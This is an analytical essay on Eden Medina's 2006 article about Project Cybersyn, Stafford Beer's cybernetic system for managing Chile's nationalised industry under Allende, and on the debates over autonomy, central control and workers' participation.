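# Eden Medina's 2006 article "Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation: Socialist Cybernetics in Allende's Chile"

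## The article and the Chilean project it describes

*Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) is an article by the historian of technology Eden Medina about Project Cybersyn, a network of telex machines (teleprinters that exchanged typed messages) and computer programs with which the Chilean government tried to manage its nationalised industry between 1971 and 1973. Salvador Allende, the president in those years, was a socialist who had won an ordinary election and meant to make Chile socialist by legal means. The project's scientific director was Stafford Beer, a British management consultant. Medina argues that the tensions in Cybersyn's design matched a struggle within Allende's politics between local control and central direction.

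The article runs to 36 pages in the August 2006 issue of the *Journal of Latin American Studies*. Medina, who had studied electrical engineering before turning to history, drew it from her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The State Machine* (2005). The thesis is a history of the Chilean state's involvement with computing, from the tabulating machines of the 1920s to the closing of the state computer company in 1991. Two of its chapters deal with Cybersyn, and much of the article's wording already appears there. Medina later expanded the research into a book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

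### Sources and aims

Recent Chilean history is hard to document because the dictatorship that followed Allende burned books, and flooding, mould and office moves destroyed many government papers. Medina therefore recorded about forty interviews for her thesis between 2001 and 2004. Many took place around the thirtieth anniversary of the coup, when Chileans had become more willing to talk about the period. She warns that exile and, for some interviewees, detention or torture may have affected these memories.

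The article relies on a smaller group of interviewees. The authorised Spanish translation, *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), lists ten interviews and one e-mail exchange. Beer spoke to Medina in Toronto in March 2001. Others on the list are Fernando Flores, the official who brought Beer to Chile; Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers; Roberto Cañete, Beer's interpreter; and Tomás Kohn, an engineer who modelled textile mills. Nearly all were engineers, managers or officials. None was a factory worker, which matters because the article says a good deal about workers' participation. Medina sets the interviews against letters, telexes and reports from the 1970s, most of them in the Stafford Beer Collection at Liverpool John Moores University. These documents have the advantage of having been written before anyone knew how events would turn out, but the collection is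 one man's papers and is therefore most detailed where Beer himself was involved.

For the thesis, Medina interviewed Vicente Poblete, who had run the Yarur textile mill, one of the first factories to join the network. They talked for three hours in 2003, and he did not remember the computer system at all. His forgetting proves little, since he was an old man by then and had spent 744 days in a prison camp after the coup. Still, the interview helps balance the memories of people closer to the project, for whom Cybersyn had been the most important event of their lives.

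Medina wrote for historians of Chile and historians of cybernetics. Allende's presidency is among the most heavily studied periods in Latin American history, yet historians of Chile had almost no accounts of its experiment with computers, and those came mostly from Beer and his colleagues or the technical press. Historians of cybernetics had written mostly about the United States and Europe, and Medina wanted to show that the ideas took a different form in a Latin American country with other politics and far fewer machines. Her third aim is more general, and the rest of the article depends on it. She wanted to show how a technical design can be political, through choices about who receives a piece of information and who may act on it.

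### Allende's Chile

Allende won the election of 1970 by 1.3 per cent of the vote over the candidate of the right, Jorge Alessandri. Popular Unity, the coalition of left parties that governed Chile until 1973, backed him. Most of the coalition believed that if the state took over the base of the economy, changes in institutions and ideas would follow, and that this could happen within the existing constitution. Working within the constitution set the Chilean plan apart from the Cuban and Soviet revolutions. Allende promised to respect election results, free speech and the rule of law.

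Nationalisation came first and moved quickly. Medina recounts that by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other private companies. The government did not fully control the pace. Workers sometimes seized their factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the official list. The "social property area", the part of the economy under state ownership, became large and ill-defined, and it grew harder to oversee each month.

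Under a 1932 decree, the government appointed a manager, called an interventor, to run each firm. The coalition divided these posts equally among its parties, regardless of the talent each had to offer. Many interventors were able and hard-working, but some knew nothing of the job and some were corrupt. Communists complained that some had adopted the old managers' way of life, including the houses and cars. In some plants, workers refused to take instructions from a manager of another party, and ordinary decisions had to wait for party meetings.

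Economic output grew in 1971, and real factory wages rose by about 30 per cent. But consumption soon ran ahead of production, inflation rose, foreign reserves shrank, and lenders abroad refused new credit. By mid-1971 the government had a growing number of factories to manage and official statistics that took around six months to collect, a problem Cybersyn was meant to address.

### The letter and the meeting

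Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. The field grew out of work during the Second World War on anti-aircraft guns, which had to aim at where an aircraft was going to be. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and published its founding book, *Cybernetics*, in 1948. Beer read it in 1950, when he was a manager in the British steel industry without a university degree, and wrote to Wiener about applying it to steelmaking. He later made a career of applying cybernetics to management.

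Medina finds that cybernetics reached Chile's government through business rather than through Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, Chilean biologists already connected to the field. The two later gave Beer's team some unofficial lectures. In 1962 the director of Chile's steel industry hired Beer's consulting firm, SIGMA. Beer was too busy to go, so he sent a team, which took on local students to help. One of them, the engineering student Fernando Flores, read Beer's books and mastered the methods.

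By 1971 Flores, aged 28, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development agency that carried out the nationalisations and would house Cybersyn. On 13 July he wrote to Beer that he was now in a position to apply cybernetic ideas to management on a national scale, and asked for advice. Beer replied on 29 July that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance to work on it. A month later the two met at Beer's London club. Flores spoke little English and Beer spoke no Spanish, so they talked in a mixture of French, English and Latin. CORFO agreed to pay Beer 500 dollars a day, and he arrived in Santiago on 4 November 1971, the first anniversary of Allende's government.

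Flores had assembled a small team, mostly of friends. They spent the next days reading the manuscript of Beer's *Brain of the Firm* and drawing up a plan, which Beer took to the presidential palace, La Moneda, on 12 November, with only Cañete to interpret. He explained his viable system model, a five-level scheme, based on the human nervous system, of how any organisation that survives regulates itself. Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed easily. By Beer's account, the president then turned to politics and said the system had to be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer finally reached the fifth and highest level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

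This well-known story is the most direct evidence that Allende himself asked for decentralisation, but the support for it is thin. Medina remarks in the article's notes that every printed version goes back to Beer. In a note to an excerpt from *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that she published in 2012, she states more plainly that Beer printed his account ten years after the meeting and told it to her thirty years after. Cañete, who was in the room, confirmed it in 2003, but he also worked on the project, and by then Beer's version had been in print for two decades. Allende left no account that Medina could compare with theirs. He certainly approved the project, because the work went ahead with state money, but his exact words are less certain.

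### The four parts

The plan had to fit a country with very few computers. Three American companies had installed fewer than fifty in Chile by 1968. The state computer company, ECOM, owned four mainframes and could spare time on only one. The team began on an IBM 360/50, the best of them, and moved to a less busy Burroughs 3500 when the wait for results passed 48 hours. An early schedule, titled "Programme Beat-the-Clock", set October 1972 as the finishing date. Beer made eleven trips to Chile, each lasting about two weeks. On the second, in March 1972, the team adopted the name Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". In Spanish the project was called Synco, short for *Sistema de Información y Control*.

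**Cybernet** was the telex network. The team found telex lines once used to track satellites and extended them, aiming to reach every nationalised firm along Chile's roughly three thousand miles. Many factories already had telex machines. Cañete sometimes won over managers who lacked one by promising a free machine, and a few private owners asked to join for the same reason. Beer described real-time control in his early reports, but in practice firms sent their figures once a day. Managers sometimes forgot, and Benadof recalled that reminding them was very frustrating. The network was working by March 1972 and was the only part of Cybersyn the government came to use regularly, most famously to keep supplies moving during the truck owners' strike of October 1972.

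**Cyberstride** was the set of programs that read those figures. Engineers visited a plant, talked to managers and in principle to workers, and chose about five quantities most important to its production, such as a raw material or a source of energy. They added the share of employees absent each day as a measure of "social unease". They used these quantities to draw a flow chart of the plant, which they turned into code on punched cards. The program compared each day's figures with a normal range and with the trend of earlier days. It discarded those that looked ordinary and issued warnings about the rest, which were meant to catch trouble before it became serious. Consultants from Arthur Andersen in London wrote a temporary version, and Benadof's group at ECOM took it over for final revision. When the first printout came on 21 March 1972, Beer telexed a colleague in England, "The whole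 thing was impossible and we did it."

The system's coverage of industry grew more slowly than its software developed. The team had hoped to connect thirty enterprises by August 1972. According to Allende's annual message to Congress, which Medina cites, by May 1973 the system included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, more than a hundred enterprises that together earned half of the sector's revenue. The figure includes firms that had joined "to some degree", so it is better read as an upper limit on how many were sending useful data every day.

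**CHECO**, for "Chilean economy", was to be a simulator on which officials could try out a policy before adopting it. The systems engineer Ron Anderton did most of the work in England, using DYNAMO, a simulation language that Jay Forrester had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Chilean group under the chemical engineer Mario Grandi checked his calculations and sent a young colleague to London to learn the method. When they tested the model on national statistics, the results were poor. Beer's team blamed the age of the statistics, which gave them another argument for daily data. A tentative model of the whole economy existed by September 1972, but Beer conceded in *Brain of the Firm* that nobody was keen to rely on it, and CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

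**Opsroom**, the operations room, is the part people remember because of its photographs. Gui Bonsiepe, a German-trained industrial designer, and his group at the State Technology Institute built it in Santiago as a six-sided room with seven fibreglass chairs in a circle. Users could press buttons in the armrests to display charts and photographs of factories on the surrounding walls. Medina explains in the 2012 excerpt that the displays, which looked like flat electronic screens, were lit by slide projectors behind the wall, and that graphic designers had drawn the flow diagrams by hand. Late deliveries from a British supplier and the search for a suitable building delayed the prototype until the end of December 1972. On 30 December, Flores brought Allende to see it, and the president sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button.

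Medina's accounts of the room's progress differ slightly. In the article she writes that it never became operational, while in the excerpt she counts it among the working prototypes the team had finished by January 1973. Both can be true, because the equipment worked to some extent but no one used it to govern.

Allende remained interested in the project, and on 8 September 1973 he sent word that he wanted the operations room moved into La Moneda. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew his government, and by two in the afternoon he was dead. Guillermo Toro, the project's coordinator since June, left CORFO's headquarters that day with its director, Raúl Espejo, carrying four packets of copied documents. The new authorities called in members of the team and other computer experts and questioned them about the system. One soldier stabbed the slides one by one with a knife. The officers soon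 lost interest, and the military eventually dismantled the room.

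## Freedom as independence within set limits

Medina's case that Cybersyn's structure reflected Allende's socialism depends on the viable system model, the five-level scheme Beer explained to the president in 1971. Beer defined a viable system as one that survives, meaning that it holds together and can learn and adapt. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, points out that in embryology "viable" means capable of independent existence.

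A system's state at any moment depends on the values of its variables. In a factory, these might be the fuel in store, the number of people at work and the day's output. Variety is the number of different states a system can be in. The model's five levels are meant to maintain homeostasis, in which a system keeps its critical variables within safe limits.

### The five levels

In a Chilean state enterprise, System 1 consisted of the individual plants, which took in materials, turned out goods and produced figures that others could use to follow their work. Beer wanted each plant to be "essentially autonomous", bound only by the limits needed to keep the whole enterprise stable. System 2, which he compared to the spinal cord, carried the figures between plants and up to the director of operations. The director, who was System 3, kept the plants running from day to day, and Beer expected most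 problems to go no higher than the director.

System 4 was a department for development and planning. Hardly any Chilean state enterprise had one, and Beer remarked that most firms of the time lacked one too. The department also linked routine regulation to deliberate decisions. It normally left the lower levels alone, but it could bring in top management if the director of operations failed to fix a serious fault within a given period. System 5 was the interventor, who set the enterprise's general direction and production targets. Medina warns that this chain of command was hypothetical and that the enterprises did not work this way.

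Beer also held that the five levels repeat at every scale, a property he called recursion. A plant has five levels of its own and is part of an enterprise, which is itself part of something larger. Beer thought the pattern ran from the cell, through the worker and the firm, to the state.

The Cybersyn prototype worked at the level of CORFO. The sector committees, each responsible for a branch of industry such as textiles, made up System 1. The telex network and the computer staff at ECOM were System 2, and CORFO's general managers were System 3. The operations room and the CHECO simulator belonged to System 4, and CORFO's senior management was System 5. The team planned matching hierarchies for the committees, enterprises and plants but never implemented them.

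Because Beer's model is recursive, autonomy at one level does not guarantee autonomy at the level below. A textile committee that is free from close supervision may still supervise its mills closely, and an independent mill may have a domineering manager. The claim that Cybersyn protected autonomy therefore means little unless it specifies whose autonomy was protected.

### Only variety can control variety

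Beer took his reason for leaving a system's parts alone from the British cybernetician Ross Ashby. Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of things the regulated system can do.

No ministry can prepare an instruction for every state its factories might be in. If a plant has six indicators and each can be low, normal or high, the plant has 3⁶, or 729, possible states. A hundred such plants, varying independently, have 729¹⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 287 digits. A ministry can reduce the variety that reaches it, as Cyberstride did by discarding ordinary figures. It can also leave the plants to handle their own disturbances, since a manager on the spot can respond in ways that nobody in Santiago has thought of.

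In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina explains that Beer therefore defined control as self-regulation rather than in the usual sense of domination, which he regarded as "a crude process of coercion". He wanted the parts of an organisation to communicate directly, so that they could adjust to changes in one another without an order from above.

This is a practical argument for autonomy. The parts must have some freedom because the centre cannot regulate the whole without their help. Ashby's law does not establish a right to that freedom, and the argument would no longer hold if there were an easier way to regulate the parts.

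### The warning and the recovery time

When one of a plant's five or so indicators left its normal range, Cyberstride issued a warning, which Beer called an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In theory, only the interventor of the affected enterprise received it at first. He could deal with the problem as he saw fit until the recovery time ran out. If the figure was still wrong, the Cyberstride staff told the sector committee. If the committee could not solve the problem, it went to CORFO's general managers, then to a meeting in the operations room and, as a last resort, to senior management.

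Engineers from CORFO and the State Technology Institute set each firm's recovery time, which was how long the firm stayed independent after something went wrong. Beer called setting these times "designing freedom", a phrase he also used as the title of a 1974 book and Medina borrowed for the article. He believed that the right recovery time would give every firm as much autonomy as the whole system could bear.

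A hypothetical textile mill illustrates the choice. It normally weaves 1,000 metres of cloth a day, and its acceptable range is 900 to 1,100. One Monday, output drops to 700 metres and the interventor receives a warning.

Suppose a loom part breaks and the mill's own mechanics need four days to replace it. The mill loses 300 metres a day, or 1,200 metres in all. Nobody above the interventor hears about the breakdown if the recovery time is set at six days. If it is set at two, the sector committee finds out on Tuesday evening and intervenes in a repair that was already going well.

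Suppose instead that the yarn is stuck at a port. The interventor cannot free it, but the committee can within a day of being told. With the two-day recovery time, the mill returns to normal after three days and loses 900 metres. With the six-day recovery time, it returns to normal after seven days and loses 2,100 metres.

If one fault in ten is a supply problem, then over ten faults the longer recovery time loses the mill an extra 1,200 metres of cloth but spares it nine needless interventions, or about 133 metres for each intervention avoided. Engineers could estimate these numbers from past faults, but they could not calculate whether leaving a manager undisturbed is worth 133 metres of cloth, and there is no correct recovery time without an answer to that question. Beer's term is apt in a way he may not have intended, because whoever sets the recovery time is making a political decision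 in technical form.

### Allende's idea of freedom

Allende used the word "freedom" more broadly. In his first annual message to Congress, in May 1971, he promised that Popular Unity would maintain and extend political freedom. He wanted workers to take part in managing their factories, which Medina contrasts with the central planning of the Soviet Union. But he opposed individualism, which he regarded as capitalist selfishness that harmed the nation. He admitted that when interests clashed, his government would favour those who lived by their own work.

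Medina adds that Allende wanted revolution to come from above, with a "firm guiding hand". Her note cites both Allende's message and Peter Winn's history of the Yarur mill, so the phrase may be Winn's.

Allende also told the French writer Régis Debray that his government would always be "in favour of a centralised economy" and that companies would have to conform to its planning. Medina quotes this remark to explain why a government committed to individual freedom would have every firm send its figures to one computer in Santiago. The remark also shows that, even if Allende did ask Beer for a "decentralising" system when they met at La Moneda, he expected the state to direct the economy.

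### How close the parallel is

In Medina's comparison, Beer's model gives autonomy to plants and enterprises and Allende's socialism gives it to citizens and workers, but both put the whole before its parts. Beer wrote in *Brain of the Firm* that managers must sometimes sacrifice the needs of one division to those of others, and Allende put the collective good before individual advantage. In both, conflicts are settled at the top, in the model by System 5 and in Chile by a government that meant to protect the workers' interests even though the law gave its opponents equal rights. Medina says the likeness was intentional, because the team designed Cybersyn to embody Chilean socialism.

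The case for calling the system socialist depends mostly on the claim about intention, since the rest would also fit many organisations that are not socialist. A bank may let its branch managers approve loans up to a certain sum, require them to refer larger ones to head office, and close a branch for the good of the business. A federal state lets its provinces govern themselves until it judges that the national interest is at stake.

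Medina offers some evidence of intention. Besides Allende's instructions, she points to two diagrams by Herman Schwember, a member of the team. One shows a worker at the centre of nested viable systems (the firm, industry, the government and the nation). The other places a worker in both System 1 and System 5, so that the same person produces and directs. But Schwember drew the diagrams later, so they may show what he hoped for rather than what the team had built.

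The model is also older than the project. Thomas traces its outline to Beer's 1966 book *Decision and Control*, and Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* dates Beer's interest in balancing central and local control to the 1950s. Beer therefore could not have devised the five levels to suit Allende. He and the team could choose to use them in Chile and look for a place in them for workers, but those intentions do not explain why the model resembled Allende's politics. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* repeats the comparison but also says, more cautiously, that Beer and Popular Unity "were exploring similar approaches to the problem of control".

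Beer and Allende also had different people in mind when they spoke of freedom. When a warning arrived, the person free to act on it was the interventor, a government appointee who managed the enterprise. If a mill has a recovery time of six days, its manager has six days to act on his own, and its workers may have no say in what he does. Allende's promises were about people's freedom to vote, speak and take part in running their workplaces, so an enterprise could have a great deal of independence while its workers had little of the freedom he promised.

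Medina also treats "the collective welfare of the state" and "the homeostasis of the system" as equivalents, but a system can easily be stable without serving that welfare. A factory can keep all its indicators in range while paying its workers badly, since most of Cybersyn's indicators measured production and the one for "social unease" counted only absences.

Thomas offers a way to sort out these meanings by separating, after the philosopher A. J. Ayer, a person's power to get what he wants within a given range of choices, the width of that range, and who or what sets its limits. He illustrates the first with a conference delegate who would like tea in the morning and coffee at lunch. She can get both only if the organisers supply them and she has a way to ask, which is Ashby's law from the chooser's point of view. In the invented mill, the telex might help the manager find a spare part,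 and a longer recovery time would widen his choices, but CORFO's engineers would still have set the limits.

Thomas uses the distinction to defend Beer. He argues that the critics forget that poverty narrows people's choices. Popular Unity estimated that half a million Chilean families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished, so a system that raised output could have made many people freer. Thomas judges those who set the limits by Karl Popper's test of political freedom, which is whether citizens can remove their government without bloodshed. He concludes that Allende respected the institutions that made this possible. This is a good answer to anyone who calls Allende a tyrant, but it doesn't settle who should set the limits inside a factory, because an elected government can still run its workplaces by command.

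### The charge of central control

Chilean journalists were blunter when Cybersyn became public in early 1973. In January the centrist newsmagazine *Ercilla* ran an article on "Mr Beer's Big Brother", after the dictator in George Orwell's *1984*. In February the right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* ran a headline saying that Popular Unity was controlling Chileans by computer. Medina reports that two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, also said the system was too centralised and abused the population.

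Herb Grosch, a computing expert at the United States National Bureau of Standards who had once advised the previous Chilean government, wrote to *New Scientist* in March. He called the whole concept "beastly" and was glad that it was "only a bad dream". He also refused to believe that Beer's team could have built such a system in a few months with Chile's equipment, and if he was right, the system posed little threat to Chileans.

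John Adams made a more careful attack in *Science for People*, where he reviewed "Fanfare for Effective Freedom", a 1973 public lecture in which Beer had defended Cybersyn against this kind of criticism. As Thomas quotes him, Adams called Beer's model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny", which would suit a master and his slave as well as a minister and a worker.

Beer argued in the lecture that the opposition between centralisation and decentralisation is a myth. He called pure forms of either "absurdities for any viable system", citing the human body as evidence. He accepted that a warning to higher management threatened a factory's freedom, but thought it more dangerous to leave management uninformed, since the failure might spread. He used "effective freedom" to mean independence compatible with the survival of the whole. He thought of it as a quantity. Once a system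 has settled objectives, he argued, the right amount of liberty for its parts becomes "a computable function of effectiveness".

Beer's reasoning works if everyone agrees on what the system is for. Adams made the best point in the exchange by observing that Chile's crisis was a dispute about exactly that. Two people who want different things from the textile industry will disagree about the proper recovery time for a mill, and statistics can't settle the disagreement. Beer further weakened his position by conceding in the lecture that the balance point might not always be computable, although he was sure it existed.

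Raúl Espejo, the project's director and one of Beer's closest colleagues, had already raised a similar doubt. When Beer sent a draft of the lecture to Chile, Espejo telexed back that social life was more than a control problem: "there is for instance the problem of power". He warned that cybernetics might serve social repression if it ignored power. Beer replied that he could not write his next book in one lecture.

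Medina considers the public criticism partly ill-informed, because the critics took "control" to mean domination. Her response is fair to Beer's intentions, but Espejo understood the vocabulary and was still worried. A 2015 review of Medina's book in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* makes a similar complaint, calling the reconciliation of a stable state with personal autonomy a sleight of hand. The review goes too far, since limited freedom is still freedom and a manager with six days has more of it than a manager with two. Espejo's question about power is harder to dismiss.

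### Who received the warnings

Beer's defence also depends on the interventor hearing of a problem before his superiors did, but the evidence suggests that he did not.

The programmer Isaquino Benadof described the routine to Medina in 2002. His office at ECOM received the enterprises' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to the telex room at CORFO. He said that nobody notified the individual interventors and that the algedonic procedure was not part of the routine. Medina suggests that the practice may have differed from the plan because the project was ambitious in scope and unfinished.

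For her 2011 book, Medina had telexes from the time, which show that when Cyberstride found an indicator out of range, someone at ECOM alerted the affected enterprise, the central telex room at CORFO and Espejo at the same time. This contradicts Benadof's memory on one point, since the enterprise did receive a warning. The telexes are more reliable than a recollection thirty years later, though Benadof may have been describing the daily results rather than the warnings, or a different stage of the project. In both accounts, no recovery time had to pass before CORFO received the information.

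The difference matters because the recovery time was supposed to protect a firm from interference by keeping its superiors unaware of a fault while the firm tried to repair it. Once CORFO received the warning too, the protection depended on its officials' willingness to hold back, and Medina concludes that the safeguards "were not very strong". The telexes do not prove that anyone at CORFO interfered early. Espejo and Benadof had no authority to make the factories use Cybersyn, so many interventors may have kept their independence only because the project lacked the power to take it away.

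## Regulating the economy and transforming society

Medina's article separates two jobs a government might give a system like Cybersyn: regulation, which keeps an existing system stable, and transformation, which changes who holds power and how people organise production. Popular Unity needed both, since it had to keep factories supplied while it dismantled the old way of running them.

Regulating the economy conflicts with transforming society because homeostasis needs fixed variables with fixed limits, and a revolution changes both. Cyberstride compared each day's figures with those of earlier days, which works for a mill that keeps operating the same way. Suppose the workers of an imaginary mill start meeting two afternoons a week to decide how to run it, and output falls from 1,000 metres of cloth a day to 850. The program issues the same warning as it would for a broken loom. An engineer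 can lower the normal range, but somebody must first decide that the meetings are worth the lost cloth, and the next reform may make the new range out of date.

Production figures also left out much of what was going wrong in Chile. Medina lists inflation, shortages, hoarding and American policy among the omissions, and adds that workers could criticise and resist the state. Sergio Bitar, Allende's minister of mining, later described the problem in Ashby's terms. According to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Bitar argued that the government had disturbed the market, which used to do much of the regulating, and had failed to replace it fast enough. He had heard a cybernetic account of events from Flores when both were prisoners after the coup. Flores came to find such accounts insufficient. He said that his problem in the cabinet had been "persuading other people", not variety.

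Members of the team saw the conflict at the time. Commenting on the draft of Beer's 1973 lecture, Espejo, Flores and Schwember agreed that cybernetics might make society more stable, but wondered whether progress sometimes required instability. Espejo telexed that disequilibrium "might be indispensable".

Beer had given a partial answer in a 1969 speech to UNESCO, where he advised managers to change a system's structure and leave its internal behaviour alone, so that it would settle into a different pattern by itself. On that view, a revolution moves a country from one equilibrium to another, and regulation resumes afterwards. The argument is coherent, but it requires someone with the authority to redesign the structure, and the Cybersyn team had no such authority over the factories.

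### From factories to government

In October 1972 Beer wrote that the target was to transform all industrial management and make Chilean industry "fully effective in one year". A month later he telexed Espejo that they were only beginning to reform the whole process of government, an idea he described as a hundred times bigger than Cybersyn. By December he had redrawn his plan to begin with the Chilean people and end with the ministry of the economy, with Cybersyn as one of several inputs.

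Project Cyberfolk was the most striking of the wider plans. Beer wanted to put "algedonic meters" in a representative sample of Chilean homes, so that people watching a political speech on television could show immediately whether it pleased them. In a passage quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, Evgeny Morozov describes a dial whose pointer moved between extreme unhappiness and bliss, and which was connected through the existing television networks. Beer wrote little about how the signals would travel. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notes *Project Cybersyn* (2022), mentions a handful of prototypes and considers it clear that the plan would never have gone further.

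Beer hoped that a government with this information would answer public demands instead of repressing them. But a pointer can show that a household disliked a speech, not which policy offended it or what the household would prefer. The government would also still decide how to respond.

Medina's article presents Cyberfolk as a stage in the growth of Beer's aims beyond the factory. However, its notes date his report on the meters to March 1972, the same month as Cyberstride's first printout and seven months before the report on industrial management. Beer had also told a London audience in October 1970, before he heard from Flores, that he was "advocating revolution". His plans certainly grew, but he wanted to remake government from early on, and it probably took little to revive that ambition.

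Some of Beer's Chilean colleagues called his larger plans politically unrealistic. In a letter of May 1973, Espejo wrote that ideological problems were secondary in the short term, and that models of practical economic problems could themselves help to dismantle the bureaucracy. Medina takes the letter as a sign of Espejo's technocratic leanings, and cites her interview with Beer as evidence of friction between the two men. Her reading seems a little hard on Espejo, who had raised the problem of power when Beer left it out of his lecture.

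### The October strike

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck owners went on strike to protest plans for a state-owned rival. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them. The truck owners refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials and blocked roads, sometimes violently. The United States government provided substantial funding for the strike.

Flores proposed a command centre in La Moneda for about thirty-five people, including the president, the cabinet, party leaders and trade union representatives. Other centres dealt with fields such as energy, transport and health. Telex machines connected them to the palace, and Flores added a secret telephone network of 84 numbers. Cybersyn's telex room at CORFO became the centre for industry. An interventor whose enterprise was running out of fuel could tell his sector committee, which asked other enterprises to send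 some. Officials also used the telex messages to find free trucks and open roads.

The article gives two figures for this work, both based on memory: 2,000 telexes a day, and 200 loyal trucks coordinated against 40,000 striking drivers. Medina cites a 2003 interview with Flores for the account of the telexes, but in her 2012 excerpt she calls the number Beer's estimate. The truck figure comes from Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO and also spoke to her in 2003. Espejo told the New Statesman that during the strike the team felt "in the centre of the universe", which conveys the team's mood better than the effect of its work.

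Other sources give these recollections of triumph some support. Silva, who used the network but did not belong to the team, valued it because a telex left a written record in which officials could find their mistakes. Schwember wrote to Beer on 6 November 1972, four days after the strike ended, that the team's influence had grown beyond anything they had imagined. He wrote too soon after the strike for nostalgia to have shaped his account, but his letter is evidence of the team's standing, not of how many factories stayed open. The story of triumph was also useful to Flores, who became minister of the economy and hoped to build support on "a certain myth" about his scientific qualifications.

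Sebastian Edwards, in *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (2026), used monthly figures for twenty industrial sectors and a model of how each depended on its supplies to estimate how the strike should have affected output. Total output fell by about 9 per cent. The four sectors that the government had prioritised did better than the model predicted, by an average of 17 points on the output index. A random choice of priority sectors would produce as large an advantage over the rest about one time in ten, and economists usually want one in twenty or less. The advantage was also uneven, and appeared mainly in state-owned sectors with simple supply chains. The result is encouraging for Medina's account, but the favoured sectors could have done better because they got the trucks, regardless of how the orders were sent.

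Even a large effect would be little evidence for Beer's theory. Shalizi argues that the government used the telex network during the strike without Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He is plainly right about the operations room, which was not ready until December. Enterprises did help one another without waiting for orders, as Beer recommended, but people in an emergency do this without knowing any cybernetics. Flores made a similar point when he told Medina to "forget technology" because the network consisted of "normal people". Medina finds this too simple, since those people needed a fast way to reach one another. The project does deserve credit for having the telex machines in place. Its team had found 400 in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed.

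The telex network did not end the strike either. Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet, a concession Shalizi stresses in response to accounts in which the government simply won. Shalizi's estimate that the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position fits the evidence well.

Workers also did a great deal to keep the country running. They guarded factories, altered machines for new tasks, delivered goods directly to the public and seized private firms that had closed. The left wanted this kind of transformation, and most of the workers who carried it out did not know that Cybersyn existed. Their changes to the machines also made the engineers' punched-card descriptions of those plants out of date.

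### Daily reports and the connected firms

After the strike, staff at CORFO used the telex messages to write a daily report on production, transport and points of crisis, which a messenger took to La Moneda. The figures were several days old, whereas the earlier national statistics had been six months old. Medina cites a surviving report of 3 September 1973, eight days before the coup, so the evidence for this reporting does not rest on recollections alone. It is harder to establish how officials used the reports. Even if a minister learned within days that cement production had fallen, the government might not have had the foreign currency to buy the missing part.

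CORFO also set up a Directorate of Informatics to connect more firms. In May 1973, Allende told Congress in a message that the system connected 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, which accounted for half of the sector's revenue. These figures come from a president reporting on his own government, but if they are right, a connected firm had on average about 2.7 times the revenue of an unconnected one. Connecting the big firms first was a sensible way to regulate an economy with few available engineers.

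A firm could also drop out of Cybersyn. Raimundo Beca, who directed ECOM and was interventor of the appliance maker MADEMSA, told Medina that work on the project stopped there when he left. He said employees had liked the production figures, which served as a basis for bonuses and encouraged them to think about the plant's output instead of their own. This is one of the few reports of a benefit to workers, and it comes from a manager with a stake in the project.

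### Workers in the plan and in the factory

The plans gave workers a larger role. Engineers were to consult them when modelling a plant, and each nationalised factory was to have a simple version of the operations room, with blackboards instead of screens, where workers could follow production and pass their decisions up to higher management. After the strike, Beer went further and wanted workers to control the system and build the models themselves. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*, an adaptation of her book, that he wanted this because he thought people who spend their working lives in a plant know it best.

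Schwember was more cautious. In a 1977 paper, he wanted workers to have channels to every level of the system, but also to accept and even demand expert advice, to avoid "confusion of their role". Beer had come to disagree, and drafted a letter to Allende saying that workers needed to do the modelling.

Medina reports that engineers in the factories had explicit instructions to work with the workers' committees, but often talked down to workers or ignored them and dealt with management. They also played down the project's politics to avoid labour disputes. Her source for the engineers' behaviour is an interview with Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile mills. Kohn was well placed to know and was criticising his own profession, but his is a single account from one branch of industry. Medina adds that the team drew up training programmes but had no time to carry them out, and that most workers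 never heard of the system.

Kohn had made a related complaint on 19 April 1973, when he wrote to Beer that managers neither accepted nor understood the "revolution in management". He had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea, and few team members even explained it. Managers welcomed the work as long as it gave them tools for "a more effective traditional management". He thought the result was "not even a halfway revolution" and could end in more bureaucracy.

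Kohn's letter is the article's best evidence on this question because he wrote it during the project, to the man least likely to welcome it. Medina concludes from it that the technology helped entrench practices that had kept workers powerless before Allende. The letter supports a slightly weaker claim, that managers intended to continue as before and found the tools useful.

In her 2011 book, Medina also questions the models themselves, because the engineers timed and measured work with techniques close to Taylorism, a method of factory management that breaks a job into measured steps and gives managers control over its pace. A model built this way could have reproduced the old relations between managers and workers, though she does not show that it did. Handing the system to elected representatives would not have settled the problem either. Juan Espinosa and Andrew Zimbalist, who studied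 participation in Chilean factories under Allende, observed that such representatives have usually become distant from the people they represent.

The chairs in the operations room had no keyboard, only large buttons that a user could thump to make a point. Beer expected that the men in the chairs would be unable to type, and he wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also said that the buttons made the room suitable for workers' committees. Medina argues that this design favoured a masculine style of discussion, assumed that men would keep most of the power, and left clerical staff out of the category of "worker".

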